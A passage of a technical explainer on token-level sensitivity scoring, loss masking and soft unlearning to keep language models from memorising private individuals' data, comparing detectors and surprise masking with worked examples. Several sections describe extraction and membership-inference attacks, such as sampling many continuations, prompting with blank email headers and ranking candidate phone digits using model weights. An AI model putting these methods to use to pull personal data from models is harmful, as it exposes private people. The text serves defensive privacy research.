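# Token-level sensitivity scoring to limit what language models learn about private individuals

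## How personal data enter a model and where token scores intervene

A language model is a neural network that developers train on large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. The text comes from web pages, emails, code and company records, and some of it concerns private individuals. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimated in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* that the Pile, an openly published training collection of 383 billion tokens, holds about 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and 280,000 US and Canadian phone numbers. More personal data enter the model during fine-tuning, a shorter second stage of training in which a company or a hospital adapts a trained model using its own documents. The model can later reproduce some of these details for a stranger.

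A developer can discard documents that contain personal data, remove the personal details from them, or keep the text and change what the model learns from it. Token-level sensitivity scoring takes the third approach. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, often a word or part of one. The trainer gives each token a sensitivity score, a number or label that indicates how strongly to restrain training on it, and then weakens, cancels or reverses the training signal on tokens that score high. Soft unlearning means doing this during ordinary training, with no guarantee that the personal data are removed. Whether it keeps personal data out of the model or only makes them harder to extract is still in dispute.

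### The loss, token by token

At every position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The text supplies the right answer. If the model gave that answer probability p, the loss at that position is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p shrinks. The loss for a whole text adds these terms up:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

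Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and xₜ for the token at position t. Take an invented sentence, "Call Ingrid Falk on 555-0142 today." An untrained eye sees seven words or so; a model might process ten tokens, with probabilities like these (also invented) at the first encounter:

| Token | p | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Ingrid | 0.0005 | 7.6 |
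| Falk | 0.0002 | 8.5 |
| on | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 555 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| - | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 014 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| today | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| . | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The sentence's loss is about 38.4, and the name and the last four digits account for 25.3 of it. English grammar doesn't help predict them. A model that was never trained on the number has at best a one-in-a-thousand chance of predicting "014".

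Training then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is a sum with one term per token, so the gradient is too. The network computes a raw score for each candidate token before turning the scores into probabilities, and each term pushes the correct token's score up with strength 1 − p. That strength is 0.1 for the hyphen, where p = 0.9, and 0.999 for the token "014". The least predictable tokens therefore produce the strongest push, and in the example sentence those are mostly the private ones.

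Token scoring is possible because the loss has a separate term for each token. Before adding the terms up, a trainer can multiply any of them by a number between 0 and 1 (down-weighting), by 0 (loss masking) or by a negative number. A token is both a prediction target and context for the tokens after it, so loss masking removes "014" as a target but leaves it in the context the model uses to predict "today".

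### Why the average loss hides a stored secret

Developers usually watch the loss averaged over many tokens. Suppose Ingrid Falk's sentence is in a training set of one million tokens with an average loss of 3. If the model learns her name and the four digits perfectly, the average falls to about 2.999975. Validation loss, which developers compute on text held back from training, does not show this change unless that text also contains her number.

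In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed that a model can memorize a number that appears only once in its training data. They added a sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a network of about 600,000 parameters (weights), much smaller than the text. They stopped when validation loss reached its minimum. Given the sentence's opening words and the first three digits, the model completed the other six. They also trained a larger model with two sets of settings. Accuracy was nearly the same, but how strongly the model memorized a planted phrase differed widely. With one of the sets, nine copies of the phrase in the training data were enough for the researchers to recover it.

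Stopping training at the best validation result therefore does not prevent memorization, and fine-tuning experiments on much larger models support this. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned models of 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters on at most 5,000 examples at a time, for up to eight epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch, they prompted the model with 12 to 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether it produced the next 20 exactly. The share of examples the model reproduced rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before validation loss or task results were at their best.

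Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss for n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens, that the model has become too sure of:

λ Σ_g [max{0, p_θ(g) − p_θ₀(g) − τ}]²

Here p_θ(g) is the probability that the model in training gives to the n-gram g, p_θ₀(g) is the probability from the model before fine-tuning, τ is a tolerated margin and λ sets the penalty's strength. For Pythia 12B, the memorised share fell from 21.8% to 6.5%. The paper's headline figure, a 40% reduction, compares the penalty with the study's own early-stopping rule (5.45% against 8.29%, averaged over models). The penalty also lowered task performance by about five points. It applies in the same way to a newspaper's stock phrase and a patient's name, and sensitivity scores could help distinguish private text from the rest.

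### Measures of what a model has stored

Memorisation here means a model's fit to details of one training record that the other records do not explain. Extraction is a narrower term for getting the model to output a training string, usually by supplying the text that preceded it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that claiming either requires a comparison with text the model was not trained on, because a capable model will complete some predictable text correctly. They gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 passages written after training ended. It reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, the latter being the false-positive rate. About a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore not evidence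 of memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

This matters for personal data because they tend to be short, but how much it matters depends on the string. For example, a model can partly predict an email address built from a name in the preceding line, but not a random phone number.

Greedy extraction prompts the model with the true preceding text and takes the most probable token at every step. It gives one yes-or-no answer per secret. Sampled extraction draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and the attacker may try many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, then n attempts succeed at least once with probability

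1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a case where greedy decoding and random sampling give different results. A model continued a training passage correctly for 36 tokens, then ranked the true 37th token second. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token and never returned to the passage, so the greedy test counted the passage as safe. Yet each random sample had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole 50-token continuation, which puts the chance of at least one success above 95% after 17 attempts. That many attempts is practical for an attacker seeking a phone number, who can call the results to find out which is right.

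Even with greedy decoding, Pythia 6.9B reproduced 13.6% of the 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers that Subramani and colleagues had checked by hand, when given up to 80 tokens of preceding text. The rate was 19.6% for email addresses and 3.3% for ten-digit phone numbers. Part of that difference may come from guessable email addresses, since the figures lack the kind of correction Cooper and colleagues ask for. An attacker does not always need the preceding text. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), GPT-J-6B was given 5,000 prompts consisting of a blank email header and produced 374 distinct addresses that occur in the Enron company emails in its training data. Checking against the training data was essential because a model asked for an address nearly always produces something that looks like one.

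A failed extraction is weak evidence that a model has not memorised a text. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gives to passages of *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, with those it gives to a later book by the same author. By that measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but an attacker making up to 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of it verbatim.

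Exposure comes closer to the stored information. Carlini and colleagues introduced it together with the canary, an artificial secret that the tester plants in the training data so as to measure its memorisation. The tester picks a format such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, plants one random instance, trains the model, and ranks the planted number among all the decoys that could have filled the blank. With R the set of possible fillings,

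exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

A rank of 1 among a billion candidates gives the maximum exposure, about 30. A number that the model has not memorised can rank anywhere, with a median exposure of 1. In one experiment, the canary ranked first, and the model rated it about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Greedy decoding would still have missed the canary, because it began with 2 and the model rated 0 as the most probable first digit.

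Membership inference is a different task, that of judging from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers usually report AUC, the probability that the test scores a random member above a random non-member; guessing gives 0.5. The simplest test uses the average loss on the text and shares the weakness described above. In *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning*, Tran, Liu and Xiong (2025) fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on Wikipedia passages and obtained an AUC of 0.578 with this test. When they subtracted the loss of a reference model, a second model used for comparison, the AUC rose to 0.985. Plain loss mostly measures how difficult a passage is, and the subtraction removes that effect.

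Results from fine-tuning do not carry over to the first stage of training. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run one of the strongest known membership inference attacks, and its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical conditions. They also found no correlation between membership inference and extraction on the same examples. A method that lowers AUC to 0.5 could therefore still leave a phone number extractable, so a defence has to be tested against both attacks.

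### Score, change the loss, test

Token-level methods follow three steps: score the tokens, change the loss on those that score high, and test what can still be extracted from the trained model. In *Surprise Masking*, a paper from OpenAI, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) scored short runs of tokens by how improbable they were under a public reference model. They dropped the most improbable runs from the loss but kept them as context. To test the model, they prompted it with roughly the first three-quarters of each planted private value and sampled 128 continuations. Approximate extraction after fine-tuning fell from 66.3% to 2.3%, while performance on the coding tasks held up.

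Any score depends on a judgment about what needs protecting, and this one distinguishes private from sensitive content. An email address on a public web page may be sensitive, but a public model may already be able to predict it, in which case the method lets it through.

### What "unlearning" can mean

Papers use "unlearning" for three aims. The first is to prevent learning, so that a phone number, for instance, never shapes the weights. The second is to keep the model from outputting a number it has already stored, for example by filtering the output or training the model to refuse. The third is to remove the stored information. Tran and colleagues call their method unlearning, although it works during training, by reversing the training signal on tokens that the model has begun to memorise.

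Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for removal that leaves a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch on the same data without the part to forget. Low scores on questions about that part do not establish this, because a model that refuses every such question also scores low, and a retrained model would still answer some of them from general knowledge.

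Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find and delete a record in a model's weights as one would in a database. Retraining without the record is the sure way to remove its influence, but it is often too expensive. Even a retrained model may produce similar text, because it generalises from the rest of its training data. If one document containing Ingrid Falk's number is removed but the number also appears on another page, the model can still learn it from there.

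Soft unlearning begins as prevention. Once the penalty acts on tokens the model has already learned, prevention becomes hard to distinguish from suppression, and output tests cannot show which has happened. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods and, for most of them, could restore much of the supposedly deleted information from the model's internal representations. They tested image classifiers, so the finding suggests a risk for language models but does not establish it.

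### Who the attacker is

The attacker's access determines how much the difference between suppression and removal matters. An attacker who can only query the model sees its replies and perhaps the probability of each token. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) assume such an attacker also has anonymised copies of the training records and so knows the words before each name. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on German hospital discharge summaries for a task in which the names played no role. The model became markedly more confident on the name tokens, but greedy decoding recovered only one name, the same number as before fine-tuning. When the attacker also supplied the name's first letter, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after it, though they covered only 15 distinct names in both cases.

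Someone who has the weights faces no query limit or output filter. They can compute the probability of any string, inspect the network's internal states and train the model further. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which a little fine-tuning, or just storing the weights at lower precision, restored information that had supposedly been removed from a model.

The last four digits of Ingrid Falk's number have 10,000 possible values. Suppose that after training, the model assigns a probability of 1/2 to the stock ending 1234 and 1/500 to the true digits, and spreads the rest evenly over the other candidates. A greedy test would produce 1234 and count her number as safe. But an attacker with the weights can score all 10,000 candidates, and the true digits would rank second, about forty times as probable as any candidate below them.

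## Scoring tokens by what they reveal about a person

Ingrid Falk's name and phone number need protection because they identify a particular woman. A trainer can look for such tokens by their meaning, using anything from a one-line search pattern to a neural network trained for the purpose. Every tool relies on somebody's decision about what counts as private, and those decisions differ enough that a detector can score very well on one benchmark and poorly on another.

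### Patterns, entities and grammar

A search pattern describes the form of a string, such as three digits, a hyphen and four digits. This pattern finds the phone number "555-0142", but also any part number written the same way. Search patterns can't pick out names such as "Ingrid Falk", because names have no fixed form. Named-entity recognition instead uses a model trained on labelled text to mark people, organisations, dates and places based on the surrounding words. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft, combines both methods.

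Researchers judge a detector by its precision (P), the share of marked text that is private, and its recall (R), the share of private text that it marks. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran several detectors without adapting them. One of them, Presidio, reached an F1 of 0.431 on a synthetic collection of personal data and 0.273 on synthetic medical consultations.

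Some private sentences contain no entity at all. *Just Fine-tune Twice* (2022) gives the example "What are you going to do about the custody of the kids?" To cover such cases it builds a detector with four tiers from spaCy, a standard language-processing library that labels entities, parts of speech and grammatical roles. Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs*, reuse the detector to pick the tokens for a training method that adds noise. One of their example sentences is "Have you finalized the settlement for the Johnson Estate in Berlin?" Under the definitions of the tiers, it changes like this:

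| Tier | What it marks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low entity | People, organisations, dates, locations | Have you finalized the settlement for the ORG in LOC? |
| High entity | All 18 of spaCy's entity types | Have you finalized the settlement for the ORG in LOC? |
| Low contextual | Also proper nouns, pronouns, subjects and objects | PRON finalized the OBJ for the ORG in LOC? |
| High contextual | Also verbs | PRON VERB the OBJ for the ORG in LOC? |

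(Yu and colleagues print the sentence unchanged for the lowest tier, which contradicts their own definition, since Berlin is a location.)

The upper two tiers select by grammar. "Finalized" counts as sensitive because it is a verb, and the same rule marks the verb in a weather report. *Just Fine-tune Twice* accepts this over-marking to get high recall from simple tools. Yu and colleagues add a check in which annotators review 1% of the sentences each epoch, half of them marked by the detector and half unmarked, and their corrections update a short list of exceptions. GPT-4o labels the same sample, and when it disagrees with the detector, either a person reviews the sentence or the whole sentence stays in the sensitive set.

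### A classifier trained to label tokens

A neural network trained on labelled examples can learn distinctions that grammar doesn't express, such as the difference between a private person's address and a company's. OpenAI (2026) released such a network, Privacy Filter, as a free download that April. OpenAI's stated goal is for models to "learn about the world, not about private individuals".

*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that starts from a small language model. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next token, then replaced its output layer, which had scored every token in the vocabulary, with one that scores 33 labels. It also let the model use up to 128 tokens on each side of a position, instead of only the text to the left. Finally, OpenAI trained the model on labelled public and synthetic text, using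 a GPT-5 family model to label public data that lacked labels. Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion weights but uses only 50 million for any one token, so it runs on a laptop.

The eight categories are private persons' names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, which mark the beginning, inside and end of a passage, or a passage of a single token. Background text has its own label, for a total of 33. The four tokens of the phone number "555-0142" should be labeled begin, inside, inside and end.

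Taking the most probable label at each position could produce impossible sequences, such as an "inside" label directly after a background label. Privacy Filter therefore uses a Viterbi decoder, an algorithm that finds the best-scoring valid sequence of labels for the whole text. Users can adjust six settings that make it easier or harder to begin a marked passage, continue it or remain in background. Making marking easier raises recall but also produces more false alarms.

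De Bourcy and colleagues tested how much the model depends on a clue such as "This is my home landline number". Recall varied widely:

| Category | No clue | Clue after | Clue before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.962 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Phone number | 0.318 | 0.574 | 0.919 |
| Date | 0.220 | 0.496 | 0.894 |
| Address | 0.214 | 0.368 | 0.414 |

The model can recognize an email address by its form, but it needs context to identify a bare phone number. It reads in both directions, but a clue that follows the number helps much less than one that precedes it, perhaps because the model was first trained to predict text from left to right. Recall also falls as the clue gets farther from the number, as when a writer introduces "marigold" as a code word for an account number and gives the number much later.

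The model card for Privacy Filter warns against treating its output as anonymised. The filter can miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and new password formats, and it can mark public places or harmless random strings. Changing its categories requires further training. None of them covers health, religion or sexuality, so the filter does not mark a diagnosis, even next to a marked name. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. A private date is defined as one that identifies a private person, but in the example in OpenAI's announcement, the filter masks the date of a product launch.

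### From a character span to a graded score

The detector and the model in training usually split text into different tokens, so a trainer has to transfer the detector's marks by character position. Tyagi and colleagues record the character range of each marked passage, then mark every token of the trained model that overlaps it. If a detector finds only "555-01" in Ingrid Falk's sentence, the token "014" overlaps the range by two characters, so the trainer marks the whole token. The final "2" stays an ordinary prediction target. Such boundary errors are common in code. On CredData, a set of code files containing credentials, Privacy Filter's F1 is 0.842 when scored by token and 0.617 by exact passage.

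So far every token gets a yes or a no. A classifier computes probabilities before it decides, and these can serve as a graded score. Tyagi and colleagues use the log-odds

s = log p(private | text) − log p

A token with a 0.3 probability of being private and a 0.7 probability of being background has a score of log(0.3/0.7), about −0.85. The decoder would probably leave it unmarked, but a trainer who sets the threshold at −1 would mark it. A trainer who doesn't want to choose a threshold can turn the score into a fractional weight on the token's loss.

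Log-odds measure how sure the classifier is, not how much harm a leak would do, so a first name and a passport number can have the same log-odds.

### Grading by harm

Jeon, Kwon and Koo (2026), in *UnPII*, propose an index of harm for use in unlearning after training. They score each kind of personal data from 0 to 1 on seven factors:

- identifiability: how uniquely it identifies someone
- sensitivity: the psychological and social harm of exposure
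- usability: its usefulness to an attacker
- linkability: how easily it connects to other data
- permanency: how hard it is to change or revoke
- exposability: how often or widely normal use exposes it
- compliancy: the legal consequences of a breach

For l exposed attributes and k = 7 factors, the PII risk index R is

r = λkl + Σᵢ Πⱼ wᵢⱼaᵢⱼ and R = tanh(r)

where aᵢⱼ is the score of attribute i on factor j, wᵢⱼ is a weight, and λ = 0.025. The hyperbolic tangent keeps R below 1. The first term grows with the number of attributes, so that a combination always scores higher than its parts.

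This formula does not produce the paper's own values. The text calls the second term an inner product, which would add up the weighted scores, but the formula multiplies them. It also requires the seven weights to sum to 1, in which case their product is at most about one in a million and the second term vanishes. The published values fit the plain product of the seven scores times about 0.49. The table sets some of them beside the value that the first term would give alone:

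| Exposed data | R | From the number of attributes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| Name | 0.183 | 0.173 |
| Phone number | 0.404 | 0.173 |
| Passport number | 0.513 | 0.173 |
| Gender, ZIP code, date of birth | 0.491 | 0.482 |
| Name, bank account number | 0.665 | 0.336 |

Jeon and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, ZIP code and date of birth together single out 87% of Americans, which is a good reason to score the combination highly. But almost all of its score comes from the number of attributes, so any three attributes would also score at least 0.482, even if together they singled out nobody.

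The index weights unlearning by multiplying each training example's loss by 1 + R. The factor is 1.513 for a passport number and 1.173 for gender, so the strongest single attribute counts only 29% more than the weakest. The factor applies to the whole example, including its harmless words. A trainer could apply R only to the marked tokens, as token-level scoring would require, but this was not tested in the experiments.

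For those experiments, Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on 1,700 synthetic question-and-answer pairs, 100 for each of ten attributes and seven combinations. They then tried to make it forget 17, 85 or 170 of the pairs using three existing unlearning methods, each with and without the index. Their main score is the harmonic mean of how well the model forgets the chosen pairs, forgets other personal data outside the chosen set, and keeps the rest of its performance. The index raised this score by up to 5%. In one of the nine settings, gradient ascent on 85 pairs, the index lowered the score until the team halved λ, which raised it from 86.05 to 89.24. Unlearning with the index took 27.5% longer on average, mostly because GPT-4o mini had to look for personal data in the outputs. The experiments compared the index only with no scaling, so they don't show that this ranking of attributes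 is better than another.

Jeon and colleagues derived the factors behind the ranking from guidance by US standards and security agencies and from health privacy law, and they intend each organisation to set the values by its own policy. In the experiments, GPT-4o set the values, giving a name 0.3 for sensitivity and a gender 0.2. Those may be fair averages, but the address matters most for someone hiding from a violent relative, and the recorded gender might matter most for a transgender employee. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that no legal or domain expert validated the values and that GPT-4o may have introduced bias.

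The other detectors rely on similar authorities. *Just Fine-tune Twice* takes its lowest tier from a US Department of Labor definition of personal data, and OpenAI wrote Privacy Filter's categories. The people in the data have no say in any of these schemes. Publishing the factor values, as Jeon and colleagues do, at least lets others dispute them.

### Words that single out one person

A list of categories cannot anticipate every detail that identifies someone. In a hospital's records, "beekeeper" may apply to one patient. Such a word is an indirect identifier, and whether it is one depends on the other records. Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, find these words by counting. They build a graph that links each person to every word in that person's records. If N(w) is the number of people linked to the word w, they put w on a blacklist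 when

N(w) < k

with k = 2 in the main experiments, so that the list holds every word that only one person's records contain. An entity recogniser adds the direct identifiers, such as names and dates.

Boutet and colleagues apply the blacklist to BERT and two related models, which learn by predicting a hidden 15% of the words in a text from the words on both sides. They never hide blacklisted words, so those words serve only as context. This is loss masking in another architecture, although the BERT literature uses "masking" to mean hiding words.

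The main data are 928 English hospital discharge summaries, with realistic substitutes for the real names and numbers. Of the distinct words, 60% occur in only one patient's records, but they make up less than 3% of the running text. Half the patients have more than 20 such words. Excluding these words as training targets therefore affects very little of the training, even though they are most of the vocabulary.

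The team trained each model for up to 32 epochs, well into overfitting, and measured privacy as the share of blacklisted identifiers that the model never produced when filling gaps. For RoBERTa Large, the biggest model, with 340 million weights, privacy under ordinary training fell from 0.97 after 4 epochs to 0.92 after 32. Replacing the direct identifiers with "X" before training gave a privacy score of a little over 0.94 after 16 epochs and lowered gap-filling accuracy from 0.83 to 0.79, because the model lost the names as context. With the blacklist, privacy stayed around 0.99 throughout. Training with differential privacy reached about 0.98, but accuracy fell to between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the model.

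A membership inference attack counted how many of a patient's indirect identifiers the model produced. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it recognised this share of the patients in the training data:

| Model | Ordinary training | Direct identifiers replaced | Blacklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.9% | 15.3% | 1.7% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 13.3% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| RoBERTa Large | 31.1% | 26.6% | 2.3% |

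Removing names, the usual precaution before a hospital shares a model, barely helped against this attack and made BERT more vulnerable to it. The protected and unprotected versions of RoBERTa Large had the same F1 on each of two medical classification tasks (0.86 on one and 0.60 on the other), though most of the network was frozen in that test.

The evaluation is somewhat circular because the privacy measure and the attack both test for words on the blacklist, the same words that training excluded as targets. The results do show that keeping these words as context did not teach the models to produce them, which was not certain in advance. They do not cover identifying details that the list missed, and Boutet and colleagues do not consider attackers who know only part of the data.

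The list can miss identifying details in at least two ways. Ingrid Falk's phone number might appear in her own file and in her brother's, as his emergency contact. Then N = 2, the count no longer marks it, and the entity recogniser has to catch it. Two words can also identify a person in combination, even if each is common. For example, several patients keep bees and several have had a kidney transplant, but only one has done both. Counting two-word sequences as well as single words roughly doubled the number of indirect identifiers, but it helps with such combinations only if the words are adjacent. Raising k to 5 lengthened the list without changing the overall result.

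The method also requires knowing whose record each text is. Hospitals have this information, but it is mostly missing from collections of web pages. Boutet and colleagues faced this problem in a second experiment, on 15,496 sentences from court judgments, and treated each sentence as if it were a person. The trends were similar, but a word found in only one sentence is a much weaker sign of identity than a word found in only one patient's records. Counting does take little time, though (0.3% of fine-tuning time on 50,000 documents, against 7% for entity recognition), and it catches misspelled and foreign names that an entity recogniser may miss.

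### How accurate the detectors are

On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages, de Bourcy and colleagues report an F1 of 0.960 for Privacy Filter, with precision 0.940 and recall 0.980. F1 rises to 0.974 on a corrected version of the benchmark. The main correction excluded about 10,000 passages that the filter had marked but the benchmark had not, where GPT-5.4 judged that a label was missing. Human reviewers agreed with all 100 judgments they checked. The team made no matching correction for passages the filter had missed, because GPT-5.4 and the reviewers agreed on those only 85% of the time. The correction changes the score only slightly, so the high score mostly reflects the benchmark, whose categories closely match the filter's.

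PIIBench is a harder test. Jha (2026), in *PIIBench*, merged ten public datasets with incompatible labels into one collection of 2.4 million passages. Tyagi and colleagues ran four ways of scoring on its 100,002 test records and counted character by character:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter, its own labels | 0.784 | 0.205 | 0.325 |
| Privacy Filter, log-odds with a tuned threshold | 0.435 | 0.625 | 0.513 |
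| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.785 |
| Surprise under a reference model | – | – | 0.280 |

Recall drops from 0.980 to 0.205, though the unit of counting also changed. Much of the drop must come from a difference in definitions, because PIIBench's 82 types of information include employers and vehicles, which Privacy Filter's categories do not cover. Tuning the threshold recovers a good part of the loss without retraining, so the classifier's probabilities contained information that its yes-or-no labels discarded. DeBERTa, an older language model, does best because it learned PIIBench's definitions. Surprise scoring is hardly better than marking all the text, which would reach an F1 of 0.274 because labelled characters make up 15.9% of the test text.

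Uppala's independent test on 32 benchmarks had similar results. Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.855 on data from the makers of PII-Masking-300k but 0.464 on the synthetic medical consultations, where about two-thirds of what it marked was wrong by the benchmark's labels. Averaged over five datasets, it did well on email addresses (0.78) and phone numbers (0.76) but poorly on personal names (0.40). XLM-RoBERTa, another older model, outperformed it after fine-tuning on about 500 labelled examples of general personal data, or about 1,000 medical ones. Privacy Filter also improves quickly when fine-tuned on examples from the target data. De Bourcy and colleagues used a tenth of the training data to raise its F1 from 0.545 to 0.962 on the collection that includes those consultations. A trainer with a few hundred labelled records from the target data gains more from using them than from a better general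 detector.

The evidence conflicts on how well the filter works across languages. De Bourcy and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.878 for Arabic and 0.895 for Russian on synthetic data. Uppala found 0.038 for Farsi, which uses the Arabic script, and 0.027 for Ukrainian. Uppala tested the filter on names in encyclopedic text, many of which presumably belong to public figures and should be left alone. This cannot fully explain the low scores, because Hindi scored 0.268 on the same kind of text. Anyone training a model on Farsi or Ukrainian data should test the filter before relying on it.

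### Why a miss costs more than a false alarm

F1 gives missed values and false alarms equal weight, but people who redact documents consider misses worse. *ASIRF* (2026), which presents a redaction system, calls a missed value a severe compliance failure and a false alarm mild. The difference is even larger in training. When a trainer masks a harmless word by mistake, the model loses only one small weight update and can still learn the word from other sentences. A missed phone number produces one of the largest updates in its sentence, and no later step reverses it.

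The more often a private value is repeated, the more likely a detector is to miss at least one occurrence. If a detector had a recall of 0.95 and its errors were independent, its chance of masking all 100 occurrences of a phone number would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Real errors tend to cluster, so a detector that fails on an unusual surname may fail on it everywhere. Tyagi and colleagues point out that two methods can mask the same share of private tokens and still differ in extraction risk, if one of them leaves every occurrence of some value exposed. They address this by copying each mask to all exact repeats of the marked string.

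A trainer can build the unequal costs into the threshold. If a miss costs C times as much as a false alarm, and p is the probability that a token is private, masking is the better choice when pC > 1 − p, that is, when

p > 1/(1 + C)

With C = 20, the trainer should mask any token to which the classifier assigns a probability above about 4.8%, or log-odds above −3. This assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate for the data at hand, which is another reason to check them on local examples.

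A detector's benchmark rank is therefore a poor guide to its value in training. Surprise scores came last on PIIBench, yet they nearly eliminated extraction in Tyagi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. In the same experiment, Privacy Filter preserved coding performance but did little to reduce extraction. The planted values included file paths and recovery codes, to which a general model assigns low probability whether or not they fit one of Privacy Filter's eight categories.

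False alarms do little harm only if the model is trained to predict the word elsewhere. The blacklist of Boutet and colleagues prevents this because it excludes a word as a target everywhere it occurs. If only one patient in a hospital takes a rare drug, fine-tuning never trains the model to produce the drug's name, and a doctor who later needs the name must rely on the model having learned it before fine-tuning.

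## Scoring tokens by how much they surprise a reference model

Surprise Masking, a method by Tyagi and colleagues, excludes from the training loss the tokens to which a public reference model assigns the lowest probability. It therefore needs no list of categories, unlike a detector, which relies on a definition of private text. The trainer scores the tokens once, before training starts.

The same operation was used earlier for a purpose unrelated to privacy. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) describes dropping tokens of high perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from fine-tuning so that the model keeps more of its earlier abilities. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) gives one reason to expect a privacy benefit. It reports that, among sequences planted in training data, those with high perplexity were easier to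 detect in the trained model, even when an unrelated model had computed the perplexity.

### Private content and sensitive content

Tyagi and colleagues call content private only if the public reference model was not trained on it, as with an internal API key. An email address from a public dataset doesn't count as private, even if it is sensitive.

For the simplest version of the method, they prove how available the unmasked text must be. Suppose the trainer masks every run of n tokens whose average surprise reaches a threshold τ. If a passage of m tokens escapes entirely, every n-token run inside it has a log probability above −nτ, and ⌈m/n⌉ such runs cover it (the brackets mean rounding up). The reference model must therefore give the passage a probability of at least

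exp(−nτ⌈m/n⌉)

With n = 4 and τ = 3, an unmasked four-token string has a probability of at least e⁻¹², or about 1 in 163,000, so anyone sampling from the public model could expect to produce it within that many attempts. For eight tokens the minimum is 1 in 26 billion, and a string that unlikely is hardly "available" in practice.

The proof also assumes that the person sampling supplies the text that came before the string. Suppose a company email opens with Ingrid Falk's full name and later gives her email address, which is her first name, a dot and her surname at the company's domain. The address is easy to predict from the rest of the email, so it may not be masked, even though the public model was never trained on anything about her. A string with low surprise is predictable from the text before it, but it may not be publicly known.

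Even a string that the public model can produce may need protection. One with a probability of 1 in 100,000 passes the threshold above, and a hundred repetitions in the training data could make it the new model's most likely answer. This matters more with stronger reference models, because they assign high probability to more of people's actual data. In the test by Subramani and colleagues, the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million weights, completed 2.7% of the personal details exactly, while the largest completed 13.6%.

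Laws also differ on whether publicly available information counts as personal data. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a large dataset scraped from the web, the personal information in the dataset is personal data under the EU's data protection regulation. Oregon's privacy law excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal data. California's has a similar exclusion, but the audit argues that residents could still exercise rights such as deletion if a business took their photo or essay from the web.

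### From surprise to a mask

The method first divides the text into windows, usually overlapping runs of a fixed number of tokens. The surprise of a window w is its mean negative log-likelihood under the reference model M:

L(w) = −(1/|w|) Σ log p_M(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens in the window. This is the ordinary loss averaged over a few tokens, except that it comes from a model that isn't being trained. The trainer selects each window with L(w) ≥ τ.

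Take the sentence "Call Ingrid Falk on 555-0142 today." again, and let the invented probabilities given earlier be those of the reference model. The window that holds the phone number has token losses of 3.9, 0.1, 6.9 and 2.3, so its surprise is 13.2/4, or about 3.3. With τ = 3, the trainer selects six of the seven windows:

| Window | Surprise | Selected at τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Call · Ingrid · Falk · on | 5.41 | yes |
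| Ingrid · Falk · on · 555 | 5.24 | yes |
| Falk · on · 555 · - | 3.36 | yes |
| on · 555 · - · 014 | 2.96 | no |
| 555 · - · 014 · 2 | 3.31 | yes |
| - · 014 · 2 · today | 3.08 | yes |
| 014 · 2 · today · . | 3.18 | yes |

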